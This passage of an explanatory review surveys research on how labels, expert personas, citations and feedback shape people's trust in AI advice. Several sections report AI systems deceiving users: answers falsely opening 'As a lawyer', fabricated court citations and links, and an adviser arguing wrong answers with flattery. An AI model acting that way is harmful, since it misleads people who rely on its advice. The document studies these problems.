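| Real author, and what people rated | "Doctor" | "AI" | "Doctor assisted by AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor: trustworthy | 4.15 | 3.87 | 3.75 |
| AI, high accuracy: trustworthy | 4.55 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| AI, low accuracy: trustworthy | 4.09 | 3.93 | 4.01 |
| Doctor: would follow the advice | 3.85 | 3.73 | 3.70 |
| AI, high accuracy: would follow the advice | 4.14 | 3.93 | 4.00 |
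| AI, low accuracy: would follow the advice | 3.69 | 3.69 | 3.83 |

The "Doctor" label raised trust in accurate AI answers by 0.45 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Mentioning that an AI had assisted the doctor removed the entire increase. The labels had no statistically significant effect on trust in inaccurate AI answers or on whether people said they would follow any of the advice.

These results don't establish that the title helped people tell good answers from bad. Accurate AI answers scored 0.46 points higher on trust than inaccurate ones under the "Doctor" label, compared with 0.17 points higher under the "AI" label. But only about 33 people saw each label, and an effect that is significant for one set of answers and not for another doesn't show that the two effects differ.

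Labels also seem to affect physicians, who can check medical advice in a way most of these readers could not. On an accuracy scale from 3 to 9, physicians who knew which answers came from an AI gave those answers an average of 7.00 and the doctors' answers 8.12. A separate group who did not know the source gave the AI's answers 8.11 and the doctors' answers 8.24. The two groups scored the doctors' answers almost equally, so general strictness doesn't easily explain why the informed group scored the AI's answers more than a point lower. However, only three physicians in each group rated each answer.

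This difference also makes another of the study's findings harder to interpret. When people saw no labels, they trusted inaccurate AI answers (4.06) about as much as doctors' answers (3.85). But the physicians who had classified the AI's answers as accurate or inaccurate knew that an AI had written them. If knowing this made them harsher, some of the answers they classified as inaccurate deserved more trust than that classification suggests.

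On legal questions, source labels seem to have helped the human experts. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) got answers to 18 questions on British traffic, planning and property law, each answered by both a lawyer and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They asked 100 people to rate, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice. Half saw correct labels and the rest saw none.

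Without labels, people preferred the AI's advice to the lawyers', at 7.23 against 6.74, a difference of 0.55 standard deviations. The preference recurred among 78 new participants, at 0.37 standard deviations. With labels, the AI's advice scored 7.42 and the lawyers' 7.30, and the difference was no longer significant. The lawyers' answers scored 0.56 points higher with labels than without, while the AI's scored 0.19 points higher. The evidence that labels helped the lawyers more is weak, because the data were only about 1.6 times as probable if labels affected the two kinds of answer differently as if they affected both equally.

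Three of the AI's unlabelled answers falsely claimed a title, opening with words such as "As a lawyer". Schneiders and colleagues cut these openings before a third experiment, in which 110 people tried to tell the AI's answers from the lawyers' and did better than chance. Three answers out of 18 are unlikely to explain all of the preference for the AI, but they show how easily an AI's false claim to a profession can get into a study that isn't testing for it.

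### Writing like an expert and having the label

The lawyers and the AI wrote different answers, so readers may have preferred one for its content or its style. Comparisons of human and AI advisers in conversation, such as *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), have the same problem. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) kept the substance of the advice fixed to separate the effect of style from that of the label.

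In one study, researchers had ChatGPT advise on eight financial decisions, including credit card debt and travel insurance. They then rewrote each answer in two styles, the measured style of a certified financial planner and the informal style of an online forum, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Each of 285 people in the United States rated four pieces of advice. Some saw a label that matched the version they read (AI, expert or online community), some saw a wrong label and some saw none.

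Among people who saw no labels, advice in the expert style scored higher than advice in the AI style on eight of ten ratings, by up to 0.60 standard deviations. When these people ranked all three versions of a new piece of advice, 47.8% put the expert style first and 20.7% the AI style. Across all participants, the expert style raised both trust and willingness to follow the advice by a little over 0.2 standard deviations.

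The labels had smaller effects. Kapadia and colleagues' *Trustworthy FinAInce*, which appears to analyse the same experiment, compares the expert label with no label across text styles. The expert label raised ratings of the source's knowledge by 0.23 standard deviations, of overall quality by 0.25 and of intended reliance by 0.21. Its effect on trust, 0.18, was not statistically significant, but this is too close to the 0.21 for reliance to show that the label changes reliance without changing trust. The "online community" label raised intended reliance by 0.19, almost as much as the expert label did, so stated expertise may not explain the effect.

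AI-style advice may gain the most from a false label. *How People Evaluate* reports that when this advice was labeled as coming from an expert or an online community, its ratings for overall quality and for fit to the person's situation were each 0.42 standard deviations higher than with no label. A false label also narrowed the expert style's lead on fit. *Trustworthy FinAInce*, which combines some of the ratings, reports no sign that a label's effect depends on the style. With so many ratings and comparisons, a few significant results could arise by chance, so the finding for AI-style advice needs to be replicated.

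Only 7.0% of participants said that the displayed source had influenced their ranking, and the rankings did not differ reliably between the label groups. The expert label's effect on intended reliance also fell almost to zero once Kapadia and colleagues' statistical models accounted for how people rated the advice and its source. The label may have shaped those ratings, so this result doesn't show that careful reading cancels a label's effect.

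None of these experiments recorded what people did with advice about their own lives. They also tested each title only in its own field, with doctors on medicine, lawyers on law and planners on money, so they don't show whether a title affects trust outside that field.

### Chatbots that speak with authority

Unlike an author label, which is separate from the text, a persona is conveyed through the chatbot's name, picture and wording. Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2025), in *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, tested four personas on 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. One spoke for the government health department, using its emblem and phrases such as "As per Health Department guidelines". A second described what most local health workers did, a third told stories about individual colleagues, and a fourth was a plain information bot.

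Each worker read four mock conversations, two on routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, and two on contested ones, such as a family's refusal of a hospital birth. About half of the bots' answers were wrong. The workers said whether they would follow each answer, which is closer to measuring reliance than a trust rating is. The table combines the routine and contested questions, and its counts are calculated from the published percentages. The AUC means the same as it did for Ana and Ben, with 0.5 as chance.

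| Persona | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health department | 35 of 39 (90%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 0.91 |
| Plain information bot | 21 of 25 (84%) | 18 of 33 (55%) | 0.65 |
| What most colleagues do | 23 of 29 (79%) | 20 of 29 (69%) | 0.55 |
| Stories about colleagues | 24 of 28 (86%) | 34 of 36 (94%) | 0.46 |

The official persona sharply reduced over-reliance without making workers reject correct advice more often. If authority simply made people defer, one would expect over-reliance to increase. In interviews, workers said that the formal tone slowed them down and reminded them of their training, whereas a friendly story felt like a colleague's confirmation. One worker noticed a mistake because the official style had made her compare the answer with what she knew.

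Her explanation depends on her having something to compare the answer with. The researchers drew the questions from government training material, so a worker who remembered her training could recognise that a supposed department guideline was false. Someone asking a "legal specialist" about an unfamiliar law has no such training to recall, and an authoritative voice might affect them quite differently. Also, only 25 wrong answers came from the department persona, which is a small number, and the individual questions were not perfectly balanced between personas.

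The workers liked the official persona least. They preferred it in 11 of its 61 head-to-head comparisons, while the storytelling persona won 53. A developer who chose the most popular persona would have picked the storytelling one, whose wrong advice workers nearly always followed.

### A title without the training

A human doctor's title is a reasonably good sign of expertise because people have to study and pass examinations to get it. A single line in a chatbot's instructions, such as "You are an experienced tax lawyer", can give it a title without adding any facts about tax. The line might still help the model make better use of what it has already learned, and many people write such prompts hoping it will.

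Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested expert personas on six openly available models. On MMLU, the multiple-choice test that Steyvers and colleagues also used, accuracy was 71.6% with no persona, 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. If a reader met both kinds of answer, the expert title would have a cue validity of −3.6 or −5.3 percentage points, meaning that answers with the title would be slightly less likely to be right.

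Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recalling facts. In one of their examples, a small model correctly calculated that the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice is 35 in 36. When given the persona of a mathematics expert, it added 3 and 6 and got the wrong answer.

On open-ended tasks the results were mixed. Another language model graded the answers out of ten. Long expert personas raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and technology, but lowered them by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains largely to better structure, format and tone. A science persona, for example, made answers more orderly without adding new facts. Readers in Kapadia and colleagues' study favored much the same qualities, so an expert prompt could make an answer both more persuasive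 and less accurate, although neither study tested this.

Some models in this study were small, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so today's leading chatbots may lose less accuracy or none. In models trained on a stronger system's worked reasoning, personas of every profession improved scores on reasoning, coding and science. The profession made little difference, which suggests that the extra text helped and the claimed expertise did not. Hu and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues that found no reliable benefit across 162 roles. If a title leaves accuracy unchanged, its validity is zero, and it still gives users no reason to trust the answer more.

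### Rules on professional titles

California restricts some of these titles by law. The state already barred people without a health care licence from using terms, letters or phrases that imply they hold one. AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends those bans to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or functionality. It also forbids wording that states or implies that a licensed human is providing the system's care, advice, reports or assessments. Health profession licensing boards enforce the law, and each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation. Nevada's AB 406 of 2025 bars companies from presenting an AI system as a therapist, psychiatrist or other provider of mental health care.

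A company that put Shekar and colleagues' "Doctor" label on AI-written medical advice for Californian patients would break AB 489. The law applies whether or not the advice is accurate, which makes it easier to enforce because a board can check the label without grading the answers. It covers only health care, so it would not apply to an AI that opened its legal advice with "As a lawyer", although other laws might.

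AB 489 also covers words that imply a licence, but it probably doesn't cover professional style in general. A chatbot can explain a treatment's risks and trade-offs in a doctor's measured tone without using a forbidden term. In Kapadia and colleagues' experiment on financial advice, readers preferred the expert style even when they saw no label.

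## What citations and links do to trust

A citation works as evidence when readers open the source and compare it with the chatbot's claim. It can also work as an authority cue, making the answer more believable to readers who never open the source. An expert tone can work only as an authority cue, since it gives readers nothing to compare with the answer.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT's help. One participant had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant accepted its answer at first, but noticed the mistake after checking the sources.

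Biswas and Lin mention *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a US federal court sanctioned lawyers for citing court decisions that an AI system had made up. A made-up decision looks like a real one on the page, so a reader has to look it up to tell the difference.

Readers have some reason to trust a human author's citation without opening it. The author risks embarrassment if a reader looks up the source and finds that it says something else, so the citation suggests that the author took some care. A language model can produce a citation without running that risk.

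### When few readers open the source

The philosopher Annette Baier associated trusting someone with not monitoring them. For example, a customer who trusts a mechanic doesn't watch the repair. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to chatbots in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. They predicted that people would trust an answer more if they could check its source, and that those who did check would trust it less.

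In March 2024, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw no citations, one or five. The citations were numerals that showed a web address when the mouse passed over them. The addresses came from a Google search on the text of the answer for some people, and from earlier participants' unrelated questions for others.

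In a study by Ding and colleagues, trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant. After adjustment for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones, which is still about 0.13 points higher than with none. The researchers conclude that even random citations increase trust, but they did not test this difference directly, and it is small enough to be due to chance.

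People hovered over a citation on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had one (9.8%). This overstates how often they checked citations, because hovering showed only an address. Some hovering may also have been accidental, since 59 of the 101 people who saw five numerals hovered at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw one. As predicted, people trusted an answer less when they hovered, but they may have hovered because they already had doubts.

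People trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, which is hard to explain because the two look the same until someone hovers over a citation, and people rarely did. If readers noticed the irrelevance on a tenth of answers, their trust in those answers would have to fall by about 2.7 points to lower the average by 0.27. But answers with random citations that people hovered over still averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. People also didn't trust later answers less after hovering over a random citation. Part of the gap may therefore be a chance difference between the two groups of people. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

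Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 people in the United States. Each person rated nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. The trust score, from 1 to 7, averaged ratings of qualities such as accuracy and completeness. One group saw the answers with their links and another saw the same text without them. Links raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12, but highlighting uncertain passages lowered trust by 0.16.

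For each person who saw links, the researchers also changed one link in each of three answers so that it was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust in those answers was 0.02 points lower, which is not statistically significant, and the margin of error allows a fall of at most about 0.05. The estimate is much less precise for irrelevant pages than for broken links. Any other links in the answer still worked, so the experiment doesn't show that people would trust an answer whose links were all bad.

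Two of the nine answers had faulty references before the researchers changed anything. The answer on how governments fight inflation included raising spending and cutting taxes, which fight deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Links significantly raised trust on only three topics, and inflation was one of them. A reader who opened that link could have seen the mistake from the article's title.

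Li and Aral counted every click on a page, including clicks on the rating questions, so their data don't show how often people opened links. People who saw links made about 0.3 more clicks per page and stayed about six seconds longer. They spent the most time on the first answer, but even there a spoiled link had no detectable effect on trust.

### A citation on every answer

Neither experiment varied whether the answers were correct, so neither shows whether citations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Citations could make people trust answers more without helping them do this. In a made-up example, Dana asks a chatbot 100 questions and it gets 70 right. Without citations, she accepts 60% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The company then adds a citation to every answer. Dana never opens one, but she now accepts 80% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones.

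The last column assumes that she opens every source and, as a result, accepts half as many wrong answers as she would without citations.

| | No citations | Citations, none opened | Citations, all opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 70 | 42 | 56 | 56 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | 12 | 18 | 9 |
| Acceptance rate | 54% | 74% | 65% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Answers handled correctly | 60 | 68 | 77 |

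The unopened citations raise Dana's acceptance rate by 20 points but leave her AUC at 0.60. She handles eight more answers correctly only because the chatbot is usually right. If it got 30 questions right instead of 70, the same change would lower the number she handles correctly from 60 to 52. Even with 70 right, she is slightly worse off if accepting a wrong answer does three times the harm of rejecting a right one, with total harm rising from 64 units to 68.

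How much citations help Dana as evidence depends on how often she opens them. If she opened the sources for a random quarter of the answers, her AUC would be about 0.64.

### Sources and explanations on right and wrong answers

In August 2024, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people in the United States eight factual questions each, along with answers from a fictional AI system called Theta. Four of the answers were wrong. Half came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, and half came with links to three web pages found by Perplexity, an AI search engine. Each person saw every combination once, so some answers had both an explanation and links, and some had neither. People could open the links but were told not to search the internet themselves.

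The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI. Because half the AI's answers were right, the AUC is also the share of questions that people answered correctly.

| What came with the answer | AI right: people agreed | AI wrong: people agreed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.45 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.48 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.53 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.52 |

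When people saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with it more often when it was wrong than when it was right. This is because the researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to be more plausible.

Kim and colleagues report that explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, with no significant difference between the two increases. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 6 points, which was not statistically significant by itself, and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The difference between these two effects was significant. Unlike Dana's unopened citations, these sources therefore improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, though only from slightly below chance to slightly above it.

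Sources also made people more confident in their final answers. On a scale from 1 to 7, confidence rose from 4.55 to 5.50 when the AI was right and from 4.92 to 5.43 when it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, about two-thirds of the people who saw sources gave the wrong answer too.

The pages that people could open were real and mostly accurate, so when the AI was wrong, its sources tended to contradict it. In ordinary use, a chatbot may repeat a mistake from a web page and cite that page, so anyone who opened the link would find the same mistake there.

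People may also have treated missing sources as a warning. In written comments, 29 participants said they had gone against the AI when it gave no sources. Each person saw half the answers with sources and half without, which made the contrast easy to notice. There would be no such contrast if a chatbot put links on every answer.

### Who opened the links

Participants opened at least one link on 25.8% of the answers with links. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened any, and 45 opened at least one on all four of their answers with links. The rate was higher in the earlier study, where 16 people checked sources in 30 of the 47 tasks for which ChatGPT provided them. Those 16 were thinking aloud on a video call with a researcher, which probably made them more careful than they would be alone.

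The next table divides the results of the larger experiment by whether people opened a link. It combines answers with and without explanations.

| | AI right: people agreed | AI wrong: people agreed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sources given | 72.7% | 80.5% | 0.46 |
| Sources given, none opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | 0.50 |
| Sources given, at least one opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | 0.59 |

People who opened a link did better on both kinds of answer, which fits with people using the sources as evidence. But they chose to open it, so they may have been more careful to begin with, or may have opened links mainly when an answer looked doubtful. People also spent longer on a question when they opened a link, an average of 2.11 minutes compared with 1.08 minutes when they did not.

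Even after opening a link, people gave the AI's wrong answer 63% of the time. Some may not have found the relevant passage on the page. In the smaller study, people gave ChatGPT's wrong answer in 4 of the 30 cases where they checked sources.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Readers can sometimes catch a mistake without looking anything up. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment contained contradictions. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Another said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

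People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions helped, but most people still gave the wrong answer. However, the contradictions occurred on three particular questions rather than being assigned at random, and the wrong answers to those questions may have been less convincing for other reasons.

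Three of the 24 explanations contained a contradiction, and all three supported wrong answers. Of the other 21, 12 (57%) supported a right answer. By the measure of cue validity used earlier, a contradiction had a validity of −57 percentage points, making it a strong sign of a wrong answer. However, that figure comes from only 24 explanations, and the researchers had told ChatGPT which answer to defend. A model may contradict itself less often when it defends an answer it would have given anyway.

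### Linking each claim to its evidence

An ordinary citation may point to a whole article, leaving the reader to find the sentence that matters. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that does more of this work for people asking a chatbot about scientific papers. It splits the chatbot's answer and the papers into separate claims and matches them. It then marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and shows relevant claims in the papers that the answer left out.

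They compared it with an interface that had ordinary citations, where clicking on one displayed the source passage. The 26 participants were scientists and engineers at NASA. Each used both interfaces, one for each of two tasks. In one task they edited an AI-written summary of four papers on Mars exploration, and in the other they edited an AI-written defence of one of the papers. The measure of reliance was how much of the AI's draft they kept:

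reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer version)

A score of 1 means that the person left the draft alone. The calculation ignores common words such as "the".

| | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in their own edits and text, from 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 |
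| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail lowered trust by about half a point, which was statistically significant, but reliance hardly changed. With ordinary citations, people who trusted the model more also kept more of its text (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was 0.06.

Lack of time may explain much of this. Participants were advised to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and many complained that the system was slow or cluttered. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Correcting a draft takes longer than doubting it, because the person has to work out what to write instead.

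The reliance score would also be the same whether someone checked the draft and found it sound or never checked it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not measure how many errors people removed, so it's unclear whether more editing would have been better. It's also unclear whether lower trust was better calibrated. PaperTrail missed some of the claims in the papers, which could make a sound statement in an answer look unsupported. In the researchers' tests, it found 62% of the claims in one reference set and 88% in another, although they think errors in the first set explain its lower score.

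### How often citations support the answer

How much an unopened citation should raise trust depends on its cue validity. Checking whether sources support the claims they follow provides only part of the answer. If s is the share of cited claims that their sources support, r is how often those supported claims are true, and q is how often the unsupported ones are true anyway, then

share of cited claims that are true = s × r + (1 − s) × q

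Suppose that sources support 80% of cited claims, and that 95% of the supported claims and 60% of the unsupported ones are true. Then 88% of cited claims are true. If 70% of uncited claims are true, a citation's validity is 18 percentage points (88 − 70). But if the chatbot leaves out citations mainly for simple facts, and 95% of its uncited claims are true, the validity is −7 points (88 − 95), even though the citations are just as good.

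Audits show that sourcing problems are common. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Liu, Zhang and Liang that found frequent inaccurate sources and unsupported statements in AI search engines' answers. In a larger and more recent audit of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

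According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, 31% of the assistants' answers about news had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, 20% had major accuracy problems, and 45% had at least one significant problem of any kind. A related BBC/EBU guide to such errors includes made-up links and false claims about which sources are available. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of the other assistants, largely because of poor sourcing (EBU, 2025). The results were somewhat better than in a BBC study earlier that year. Companies have updated their models, so current rates may differ.

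The 31% is a share of answers, not citations, so it doesn't mean that 69% of citations support their claims. An answer with five citations counts as a problem if one is seriously misleading, and an answer can also count if it should have cited a source but didn't. The published figures also don't compare the accuracy of answers with and without citations, a comparison that someone who never opens a link would need.

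The figures put limits on how much a reader could learn about an answer's accuracy by checking its sourcing. Out of 100 answers, 31 had serious sourcing problems and 20 had major accuracy problems. If both kinds count towards the 45 with any significant problem, at least 6 answers had both. If exactly 6 did, 19% of the badly sourced answers were inaccurate (6 of 31), compared with 20% of the rest (14 of 69), so a reader who found bad sourcing would learn almost nothing about accuracy. At the other extreme, if all 20 inaccurate answers were badly sourced, a reader could have avoided them all by rejecting the 31 with bad sourcing.

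## How often people follow wrong answers, and whether experience corrects them

Someone who never opens a chatbot's sources can still learn from experience. If she copies its answer onto a tax form and the tax office rejects it, she has reason to trust the next answer less. The rejection is feedback, meaning information from outside the chatbot about whether its answer was right. Experiments published in 2026 measured how often people follow wrong answers and how much feedback, money and their own knowledge protect them.

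### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind before the right one. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10. Participants could consult an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it randomly give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

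The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 238 of whom had the assistant. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. This gives an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

People without the assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which it was right and 31.5% of those on which it was wrong, including puzzles where they didn't consult it. Wrong advice clearly did harm. But the assistant was right about half the time, and the average of 71.0% and 31.5% is 51%, five points better than people managed alone. If people went on using it in the same way whatever its accuracy, then

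share of puzzles solved = 31.5% + 39.5% × (share of the assistant's answers that are right)

and it would need to be right only about 36% of the time for people to do as well with it as without it.

Access to the assistant raised people's average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, more than it raised their accuracy. Confidence was not significantly lower among those who happened to get more wrong answers.

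Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which someone hands over a task but keeps thinking about the problem, as when using a calculator. Across their three experiments, people who consulted the assistant when it was wrong gave its answer 73.2% of the time. The researchers count all of these cases as surrender, which probably overstates how often it happened. The assistant's wrong answer was the one people tend to think of anyway, and people without the assistant got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Some people who gave the assistant's answer may have reached it by themselves, or checked the explanation and missed the mistake.

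In another experiment, a 30-second limit made people less accurate but didn't clearly change how they treated right and wrong advice. Money and feedback had more effect. Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online, paid some of them $0.20 for each right answer, with a chance to win more in a lottery, and told them after every puzzle whether they were right. The table covers puzzles on which people consulted the assistant.

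| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers followed | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| AUC | 0.54 | 0.67 |

People became better at telling the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones, not just more sceptical. But the experiment can't separate the effect of payment from that of feedback. It is also unclear whether people learned anything about the assistant, because payment and feedback went with higher accuracy even on one puzzle that everyone attempted on their own (64.2%, against 42.4% without them). People who discover that their first answer was wrong may start to expect a trick, and someone who can solve the puzzle will notice when the assistant gets it wrong.

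### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

Every participant in those experiments had to give an answer. Outside the laboratory, people can also say they don't know, which is often better than acting on a guess. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this choice with 3,132 people.

The five experiments asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Few people remember such details, and they rarely appear in the text that language models learn from. The advice came from StepFun's model Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. In four experiments, people in the AI groups could choose whether to see the model's answer to each question. The fifth showed the answer automatically.

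Access to the AI cut the share of "I don't know", blank and meaningless responses from 36% to 6% in the first experiment and from 44% to 3% in the second. The other three experiments varied whether accuracy affected people's pay. Some participants gained $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and had no change in pay for saying they didn't know. The table gives the results for the 843 people in the fourth experiment, who were reminded of this rule on every question. The last row is what remains after subtracting the other two.

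| | No AI, no money at stake | AI, no money at stake | No AI, money at stake | AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Right | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Wrong | 40% | 87% | 32% | 76% |

With no money at stake, the share of right answers fell by 17 points. People must also have given up right answers they would otherwise have reached, because the share would not have fallen if the AI had only filled gaps in their knowledge.

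Under the payment rule, a person should answer only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Over the six questions, people without AI lost about 3 cents on average, while those with AI lost about 36 cents. Yet people with AI were far more confident. In the experiment that measured confidence, the average with no money at stake was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without. With money at stake, it was 73.5 with AI and 37.7 without.

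Money made people somewhat more careful. They asked for the AI's answer on an average of 4.53 of the six questions instead of 5.27, and they got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would increase "I don't know" responses less when AI was available, but they found no significant difference of this kind in any of the three experiments. They did not record whether people who rejected the AI's answer had looked for a better one elsewhere.

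Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, that showing people an AI's answer differs from letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant. The difference seems to matter little for how often people say "I don't know". When the answer appeared automatically and no money was at stake, these responses fell from 35% to 1%, much as they did when people had to ask for it.

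The researchers chose the questions and the model so that the advice would be wrong. The experiments therefore measure what happens when people have access to wrong advice, not the average value of AI help. When the researchers gave the same questions to three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. If participants had just as readily followed a model that got five of the six questions right, they would have scored far above the 28% that people scored alone. Saying "I don't know" less often would then have been an improvement.

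Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who followed the advice could not have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But whether delegating is sensible depends on what people could know at the time. Participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the AI, and someone whose chatbot is usually right on other subjects might reasonably have expected the AI to be right.

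### Five conversations with an adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, by Cameron Jones and colleagues (2026), tested whether a chatbot's short history of good or bad advice changes how often people follow its next piece of advice.

In the first experiment, 123 American undergraduates answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two options. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9, though day 5 is tempting. The students got 49% of the questions right, about the same as guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, and warned the students that it might not always be correct.

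For the first four conversations, the researchers chose questions the student had answered very confidently, two correctly and two incorrectly. Depending on the student's group, the adviser argued for the right answer on all four, on two or on none. After each conversation, students learned the right answer. The fifth question was one the student had been unsure about, and the adviser always argued against the student's original answer. A second experiment, with 128 students, was the same but without feedback.

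The table shows how often students adopted the adviser's answer to the fifth question.

| Adviser's record on the first four questions | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Right half the time | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record had no detectable effect on how often students followed its answers. With feedback, students followed the consistently wrong adviser less, but most still followed it after seeing it give four wrong answers out of four. Some would have changed their answer anyway because they were so unsure of it. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

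Students who received feedback knew that this adviser was poor, rating its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for the adviser that had always been right. Their trust had fallen further than their reliance, perhaps because they had no better answer of their own.

### Talking people out of a right answer

A third experiment made the adviser's task harder by using, as the fifth question, the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and to have a conversation or see a static hint, a single line giving the adviser's answer without reasons. The table shows how often students gave up their right answer.

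| | Conversation | Static hint |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, adviser previously always right | 67% | 25% |
| Feedback, adviser previously always wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, adviser previously always right | 38% | 19% |
| No feedback, adviser previously always wrong | 48% | 16% |

On a question where the adviser was wrong, students given feedback followed the previously helpful adviser 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. This is good evidence that they learned from the record, but everyone who followed the adviser on this question was over-relying on it. A good record made students about three times as likely as a bad one to abandon a correct answer. Feedback had taught them how accurate the adviser had been so far, which didn't help them notice its first mistake.

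Without feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong still persuaded 48% of the students it talked to, compared with 38% for the adviser that had always been right. The difference could easily be chance.

Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of students and hints persuaded 17%. When students received feedback, a good record also made them rely more on bare hints, and its effect on hints did not differ significantly from its effect on conversations. Students therefore didn't need to build rapport with the adviser to learn from its record. They may have just learned how often its answers were right, as they might with a weather forecast.

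The content of the AI's messages may also have mattered. Across all the experiments, flattery in its opening message was associated with greater success, and appeals to authority with less. But appeals to authority were rare, and their link to success was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the other things the AI did. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the AI may have flattered people who already seemed inclined to agree.

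### Human advisers

In the fourth experiment, American adults recruited online got advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. Everyone got feedback, and the adviser was right on either all or half of the first four questions. On the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the person being advised and was right about half the time.

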